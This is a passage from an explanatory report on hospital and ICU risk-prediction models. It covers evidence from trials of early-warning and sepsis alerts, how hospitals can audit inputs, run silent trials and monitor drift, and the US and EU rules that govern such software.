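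NEJM Journal Watch calculates that the system would have to cover 250 patients to prevent one death. That figure uses the unadjusted death rates, which are harder to compare because the group without the icon had 12 ICUs and the group with it had nine. With the adjusted ratio, the number is closer to 300.

The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the trial excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care order before any outcome occurred. If a red icon led doctors to discuss such an order earlier, a patient who received one and later died would be left out of the analysis. The trial excluded 18,156 hospital stays for all reasons combined, so a small difference between the groups in how many patients received these orders could affect the result.

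The second is that the analysis counted only each patient's first event. A patient who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there was counted as a transfer, not a death, and transfers were more common with the icon. This can't explain the whole result, because the units with the icon had only about 60 to 100 extra transfers, while at the other group's death rate they would have had 133 more deaths than they did. A count of all deaths in each randomised group, including those after a treatment limitation, would settle both points.

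The main results also combine wards and ICUs, so they don't show whether the icon helped patients who were already in intensive care.

### Early warnings on ordinary wards

CHARTwatch, which grew out of the Toronto model by Verma and colleagues, runs on a general medical ward at St. Michael's Hospital. *From compute to care* reports that the system updates each patient's risk every hour and pages the doctors and the nurse in charge when a patient becomes high risk. The hospital also introduced a care pathway for these patients. Nurses used the risk information to decide whom to monitor and how to divide patients among themselves, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*.

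Verma and colleagues' 2024 evaluation was a non-randomised before-and-after comparison. HospiMedica's *AI-Based System Reduces Risk of Unexpected Deaths in Hospitalized Patients* reports 4,023 admissions during 19 months with the system and 9,626 during the 43 months before it. The evaluation also used 8,470 admissions to specialist wards without the system as a comparison.

Deaths outside palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%. *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024), Unity Health Toronto's own announcement, reports this as a 26% reduction after adjustment. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction to no reduction. Deaths also fell on the specialist wards, from 2.1% to 1.9%. Subtracting that change leaves a reduction of 0.3 percentage points, or about 12 deaths, which could easily be due to chance.

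The model also classed more patients as high risk in the period before its use (17%) than during it (12%). Alerts can't easily explain this, because the model classes a patient as high risk before staff receive the first alert. The patients or their records had probably changed, and the statistical adjustment may not have removed the whole difference. The study also left out palliative patients, as the emergency medicine podcast The SGEM (2024) notes. As in CONCERN, the measured death rate could therefore fall if alerts led to earlier palliative care.

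Stronger evidence supports the Advance Alert Monitor at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system. Nurses at a remote centre review each alert and contact the hospital's rapid response team, which treats patients who are getting worse on a ward. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) studied the system as 19 hospitals introduced it one after another between 2016 and 2019. The study excluded patients in intensive care.

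One study of a hospital alert system compared 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert went to the nurses with 28,462 in which the patient reached the same cut-off before the system was running. The risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Using the same cut-off made the two groups more comparable than all patients before and after the system was introduced. But the hospitals did not join in random order, and other improvements in care over those years could have contributed to the lower risk.

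### The model or the response?

Kaiser Permanente's hospitals introduced the model at the same time as a team of nurses to act on its predictions. The study therefore measures the effect of the whole programme and can't show how much of the benefit came from the model.

Two earlier trials suggest that an accurate alert may achieve little by itself. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (2013), 10.4% of general ward patients with an alert died, compared with 1.2% of those without one. But patients whose alerts were sent to a nurse were no less likely to die or move to intensive care than patients whose alerts were not.

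The hospital then tried a stronger response in *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (2014), sending the alerts to the rapid response team for some of 571 ward patients and hiding them for the rest. Death rates were similar, at 7.3% and 7.7%, but patients whose alerts reached the team left hospital about a day earlier. With so few patients, the trial could have missed a real effect on deaths.

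When a trial tests a model together with a response team, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the model. Suppose 200 of 1,000 high-risk ward patients die under usual care, and 170 die when a model directs a response team to them. A simple score based on vital signs might have sent the team to most of the same patients, with 175 deaths. A trial comparing usual care with the full programme would find 30 fewer deaths, but only five of those would be due to using the model instead of the simple score. To measure that difference, a trial would have to give both groups the same team, directed by the model in one group and by the score in the other.

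The benefit may also be smaller in intensive care. A ward patient can go for hours without being checked, and an alert can bring a doctor to the bedside or lead to a transfer to the ICU. An ICU patient already has continuous monitoring and a nurse close by, and cannot be moved to a higher level of care. Results from wards are therefore weak evidence that a mortality model would save lives in an ICU.

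A newer randomised trial, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested a model that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) instead of health records. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died when doctors received the model's alerts, compared with 4.3% when they didn't (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). Most of the benefit was in patients with high-risk recordings, who also received more intensive care, which again suggests that the alerts helped by changing treatment. The trial was not limited to ICU patients, so its results don't show how much such alerts would help in the ICU.

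### Epic's sepsis models

Many hospitals use a prediction model that comes with their record system. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that independent tests of the model then found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The lowest figure matches the one Kamran and colleagues found for predictions made before clinicians first suspected sepsis.

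In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which learns from each hospital's own records (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the first version. These figures come from Epic and are reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

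Wong and colleagues tested both versions on live data from 227,091 emergency and hospital visits in four health systems between 2023 and 2025. For each health system, they chose the cut-off that identified 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC, second version | Cut-off (0 to 100) | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
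| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The second version was better than the first everywhere. The first had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct. Before staff had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the second had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90, clearly better than the first.

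The cut-offs differ too much for one hospital to copy another's. A score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not in the other three systems. The last column shows patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. The test excluded these patients because Epic advises against relying on the model's predictions at that stage, but a hospital would still have to find them some other way.

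False alarms remain a problem. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones much more accurate.

The comparison between versions may favour the second, because staff saw its alerts but not those of the first. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, since the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch. They did not separate ICU patients from others or measure whether the model reduced deaths.

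### How many ICU models reach patients

*Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025), the most recent large review, covered 1,263 studies of AI for adult intensive care, found in searches from July 2020 to June 2024. Researchers had connected the model to a working clinical environment in only 25 of them (2%). Five of the 25 hid the output from staff, five tested whether the model was practical to use and 15 measured its effects. None described a model in routine use.

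| Purpose of the model | Studies on stored data only | Studies in a clinical environment |
|---|---|---|
| Predict death | 403 | 0 |
| Predict complications | 391 | 5 |
| Predict length of stay | 52 | 0 |
| Analyse videos or images | 49 | 13 |
| Predict readmission | 27 | 0 |

Death was the most commonly predicted outcome, but none of the models in the 403 studies that predicted it had reached a clinical environment. Between 2020 and 2024, the share of studies that tested a model on outside data rose from 14% to 34%, while the share that connected a model to clinical work rose only from 1% to 3%.

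The count covers only published studies, so it misses products that hospitals use without publishing an evaluation. The table lists no readmission model in a clinical environment, although Pacmed Critical was already running in Dutch ICUs before the search ended. The review also excluded models designed for use beyond the ICU, which would rule out CONCERN. More models are therefore in use than the table suggests, but there may not be more with published evidence of benefit. A later overview of reviews, *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, also describes the evidence on real-world impact as sparse.

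Some hospitals use such models for purposes other than bedside decisions. UPMC, an American hospital group, ran a programme to take patients off ventilators sooner and used a model to adjust for how ill patients were when comparing its 42 ICUs. Whitmore, in *Intensive Improvement*, reports 2,483 fewer ventilator days in 2023 after this adjustment, or about 59 per unit. The model's contribution is unknown because there was no control group and the programme also included staff training and daily breathing tests. Using a model this way is easier to justify than using it to predict an individual patient's outcome, because an error for one patient affects a unit's average only slightly and does not decide anyone's treatment.

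## How can a hospital test and monitor such a model, and what do regulators require?

Few trials have covered ICU models, so a hospital that wants to use one has to check for itself whether the model works there. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, usually from the supplier of their record system. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had tested their models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. The survey covered all predictive models, not only those for ICUs, and a hospital could presumably answer yes after calculating a single AUROC.

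A fuller check could follow these steps:

| Step | Faults it can find | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the decision and the prediction time | The wrong outcome, or a prediction that arrives after staff have decided | Errors in the data |
| 2. Audit every input | Fields that staff fill in after the prediction time | Delays that nobody has documented |
| 3. Replay stored records | Programming errors that let in later data | Entries that a correction has overwritten |
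| 4. Test on local patients, by period and subgroup | Poor ranking or calibration | Differences between stored and live data |
| 5. Run a silent trial | Missing, late or wrongly formatted live data | How staff respond to the predictions |
| 6. Switch on in stages | Extra work, ignored alerts, harmful responses | Small effects on deaths or readmissions |
| 7. Monitor | Broken data feeds, changes in practice | Whether better care or a worse model explains a change in accuracy |
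| 8. Apply rules for updating or switching off | Faults that cross a limit set in advance | Faults that nobody measures |

### The decision and the inputs

A hospital can start by stating in one sentence what the model should predict, for whom and when, for example: "At 08:00 each day, the model estimates, for each patient whom doctors may move to a ward that day, the risk of death or an unplanned return to intensive care within seven days of leaving." This rules out a model that predicts 30-day readmission or that needs data from after 08:00.

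Lyu and colleagues call their version a "prediction contract". Every model in their comparison makes its prediction 24 hours after ICU admission, using only events recorded by then. About a quarter of their 236,906 ICU stays had ended before that time, so readers can also tell from the contract which patients the results exclude.

The team then lists every input and finds out when it becomes visible in the record system. Albu and colleagues recommend documenting what each timestamp means and how long staff usually take to record the entry. They warn that habits differ too much between wards to document completely, so the team also has to ask the people who enter the data. An invented audit for the 08:00 model might look like this:

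| Input | When it becomes visible | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation from the monitor | Within minutes | Keep |
| Blood test drawn at 06:00 | When the laboratory reports it, between 07:00 and 09:00 | Use the latest result reported by 08:00 |
| Nurse's check for confusion | When the nurse files it, sometimes at the end of the shift | Go by the filing time |
| Total days in the ICU | After the patient leaves | Replace with days so far |
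| Diagnosis codes for this stay | After hospital discharge | Replace with problems listed before 08:00 |
| Number of earlier ICU stays | At admission | Keep, if the training data go back as far as the live records |
| Request for a ward bed | Once a doctor has decided to move the patient | Remove |

Albu and colleagues describe how even the number of a patient's earlier stays can be misleading. If the stored data begin in 2014, a patient admitted that year seems to have no earlier stays, whereas the live system may hold records from long before.

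Staff sometimes file the bed request the evening before, so a check based only on times would not catch it. The team removes it because it reveals the decision the model is supposed to inform, though a bed manager's forecast could include it.

### Replaying records and testing on local patients

The replay test compares inputs built from the complete record with inputs built step by step, which shows whether the code follows the audit. Albu and colleagues also suggest reading a random sample of admissions to check the order of events. For example, an entry from the ICU's own software dated before the patient reached the ICU may point to a shifted date. A replay can't recover the original values of entries that staff have since corrected. The hospital can start saving a copy of the inputs at 08:00 each day, but this helps only with future patients.

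A hospital also needs to check that the outcome label is correct. In *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, Po, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 40,971 hospital stays in Taiwan, in and outside intensive care. While revising the article, they found that their 30-day readmission label counted only returns on days 15 to 30, so it marked patients who came back only in the first two weeks as not readmitted. Correcting the label raised the readmission rate from 9.7% to 20.8%, and the team had to rerun every analysis.

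With the label corrected, a model trained on patients from 2017 had an AUROC of 0.816 in 2018. Its average predicted risk was 21.8% and the actual rate was 20.7%. A hospital might have stopped there, but the more detailed results were much less reassuring:

- A category for planned admissions or discharges accounted for 62.5% of the total importance of the inputs. Of the patients in it, 74% returned within 30 days, many of them probably for scheduled treatment. When the team excluded these patients and refitted the model, the AUROC fell to 0.726.
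- The original model's AUROC was 0.825 for patients who went home but only 0.539 for those who went to a care facility.

Even 0.726 is well above the 0.527 scored by the hospital's existing rule for flagging patients, although the rule's score includes the planned cases. The model may still be useful, but for fewer patients than the first result suggests.

Small units will struggle to repeat this kind of check. If 70 patients a year return or die after leaving the ICU, a subgroup making up a tenth of all patients would have about seven such cases a year, so the team may need several years of records.

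### What silent trials have found

A silent trial is often the first test on live data. Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026) ran one for six months at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, described in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. Their model predicts whether a child with heart disease will stay for one to three days or for longer.

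| | Stored test data | Silent trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or admissions | 302 | 1,052 |
| All predictions that were correct | 88% | 78% |
| Short stays identified | 79% | 70% |
| Long stays identified | 91% | 82% |

The article describes the two sets of results as consistent, but the share of wrong predictions nearly doubled, from 12% to 22%. Judging by the figures, short stays were more common in the silent trial, but that would explain only one or two percentage points of the increase. Late data entry could explain more, because the inputs include diagnoses and procedures, which hospitals often code after the event. The team could check this by extracting the same six months of data from the stored records and comparing the two versions, as the Michigan team did for its infection model.

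The drop can be far larger. *The silent trial* describes a model that detects a blocked kidney in infants from medical images. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than chance. The infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After the team corrected for these differences, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two further silent datasets. An ICU model has different inputs, but a change in data format or unit of measurement could cause a similar drop.

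Po and colleagues plan to record missing data, predictions, outcomes, subgroup results and the expected workload for nurses during their silent trial. A few weeks may be enough to test the data feed, but testing calibration takes longer because a unit with 70 returns or deaths a year would have only about 35 in six months.

Silent trials have no agreed standard yet. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* finds that they have received less attention than model development or formal clinical evaluation. An international project called CANAIRI is writing guidance, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

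### Switching on in stages

A hospital with several ICUs can introduce the model to them in random order and compare the units that have it with those that do not yet have it. A hospital with one ICU can alternate periods with and without the predictions, as the MIRACLE study does.

Neither design is likely to show whether readmissions fall, because detecting a change can take about 10,000 patients per group. A single hospital can still measure how often doctors open the prediction, how often they change a plan because of it and how many extra ICU days follow. It should decide beforehand which results would stop the rollout and count deaths that follow a decision to limit treatment.

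### Monitoring after the switch

Suppose a unit discharges 1,000 patients a year, or about 83 a month. The model flags 22% of them, and 7% of all discharged patients return or die within seven days. In a typical month, the unit has 18 flags and six returns or deaths.

Checks on the inputs are the fastest because they don't require outcomes. One common measure of drift, the population stability index, compares the share of patients in each category now (nᵢ) with the share in a reference period such as the silent trial (rᵢ):

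PSI = Σ (nᵢ − rᵢ) × ln(nᵢ / rᵢ)

If staff measured lactate in 30% of patients during the silent trial and now measure it in 60%, the population stability index is 0.3 × ln(0.6/0.3) − 0.3 × ln(0.4/0.7) = 0.38. By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, a value above 0.25 is a large change. The index doesn't measure whether the predictions have become worse, since a large change in an unimportant input may do no harm.

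Albu and colleagues list ordinary reasons for such changes. A hospital may stop recording an item to reduce nurses' workload, introduce new software one ward at a time or record less at weekends. The team should therefore compare each ward with its own earlier data, and each Saturday with earlier Saturdays.

The number of flags is almost as quick to check. If it rises from 18 to 35 in a month with the usual number of discharges, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the team should look for a broken data feed or a change in the patients. The team should also count patients who received no prediction, because a model that has stopped running produces no false alarms and can therefore seem to be working well.

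Checking calibration takes longer because monthly counts vary by chance. If a perfectly calibrated model predicts about six returns or deaths a month, ten or more will still occur in about 7% of months, or nearly once a year. Over a whole year, with 70 expected, any total from about 54 to 86 would be compatible with chance. The unit can therefore detect an error of about a quarter in the average predicted risk after a year, but not after a month. A running total of actual minus predicted events can reveal a persistent error sooner than separate monthly figures.

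Monthly AUROCs are even less informative. With six events among 83 patients, an AUROC of 0.72 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.95.

Measuring outcomes too early causes another error. On 1 July, seven-day readmission data are complete only for patients who left by 23 June. If the team includes everyone who left in June, some readmissions won't have happened yet and the month's rate will look too low. For death in hospital, the team may wait weeks for the last patients to leave or die. Excluding those patients removes many of the sickest, so it is better to follow every patient for a fixed period, such as 30 days.

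Even complete outcome data are hard to interpret once staff can see the predictions, because successful treatment can make a correct warning look false. The record also may not show who used the prediction. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) points out that a risk score in a database doesn't prove that a clinician saw it before deciding. A team can recalculate old scores, but that doesn't show whether anyone acted on them.

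The record may also show what happened to a patient but not what the doctor decided. For example, a doctor may see a high predicted risk and decide to keep a patient, but then have to discharge them because an emergency admission needs the bed. The database shows only the discharge, as if the doctor had ignored the warning. The hospital should therefore log when the prediction appeared, who opened it, what that person decided and what happened next.

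### When to update the model or switch it off

Limits are easier to agree on before anyone depends on the model. A hospital might hide the predictions on any day when more than 5% of patients lack one, or when the number of flags is far outside its usual range. If the number of actual events over a year differs from the number predicted by more than a quarter, the team would investigate, and would recalibrate the model only if changes in treatment don't explain the gap. These limits are examples, and a larger hospital could set tighter ones.

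Any change to the model, its cut-off or its data feed can introduce a fault, so the new version should go through the replay test and a short silent trial. The hospital should keep the old version in case the new one fails, and it should name someone who can switch the model off at any hour. If the hospital bought the model, the contract should specify who monitors the model and who may change it.

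### What the reporting checklists ask

Three checklists can help a hospital judge published evidence about a model:

- TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024, covers how to report a prediction study. Researchers should define the outcome and its time horizon, state how and when they measured each input, and explain how users should handle missing or poor data.
- PROBAST+AI, which Moons, Damen and colleagues published in 2025, helps readers judge whether a study's design or analysis could bias its results. One concern is whether every input would be available when someone uses the model.
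- DECIDE-AI, which Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues published in 2022, covers early tests in live care. Researchers should describe where the input data came from, when in the workflow staff used the system and how they reached the final decision.

A study can follow a checklist and still contain leakage, for example if it reports when nurses drew blood but not when the results arrived. PROBAST+AI's question about availability is therefore the most useful one for finding leakage, but readers can answer it only if the article gives enough detail.

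### US device rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out which prediction software it treats as a medical device in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance of 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, but it explains how the FDA interprets the law. Software for health professionals is exempt only if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart-monitor trace.
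2. It works with medical information of the kind clinicians discuss, such as a single laboratory result.
3. It supports a professional's decision without giving a specific diagnosis or directive.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

Most ICU alarms fail the fourth criterion. The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet it, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. In its guidance, the FDA also warns that people rely too readily on automated advice, especially in urgent situations.

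| Example in the guidance | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for planning before the operation | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care | Device |
| Analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings and alerts staff to deterioration | Device |
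| Detects sepsis and raises an alarm | Device |
| Predicts hospitalisation for heart failure from data such as daily heart rate and blood pressure | Device |

An hourly mortality alarm in the ICU would therefore almost certainly be a device. A readmission score for the morning round is harder to classify, and the guidance has no matching example. Doctors usually have time to review such a score, which favours an exemption. But the heart-failure example shows that the FDA can treat a predicted hospital stay as a specific, time-critical output. A model that uses repeated monitor readings could also fail the first criterion.

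### US disclosure rules

Since January 2025, a separate US rule has required suppliers of certified record systems to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool, such as its training data, intended patients, validation and known risks. Suppliers must also manage the tool's risks. Both requirements are about to end. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that they covered readmission scores and that a new federal rule, HTI-5, removes them.

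The proposed version of *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), would have removed 34 of the office's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes 14, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). It still drops the AI disclosures, often called model cards, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).

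The final text, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), was published on 28 October and takes effect on 27 December 2026, with some parts following on 1 January 2027. The old disclosure duty therefore remains formally in force in early December. It applies to software developers and has never required hospitals to test a model on their own patients. A hospital can still ask for the same 31 facts in its purchase contracts.

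### EU rules

In the European Union, software that informs treatment decisions is generally a medical device and needs a CE mark, which Pacmed Critical has. The EU's AI Act classifies an AI medical device as high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess it. The Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, technical documentation, automatic logging and human oversight.

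An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. The National Law Review says they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and credit assessment. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, they will apply from 2 August 2028. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, and Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* give medical devices as an example of such products. The 2028 date therefore applies to an ICU model sold as a high-risk medical device. Until then, its maker must still comply with device law.

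The duties could change again before 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making device law the main framework for AI medical devices, as Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains.
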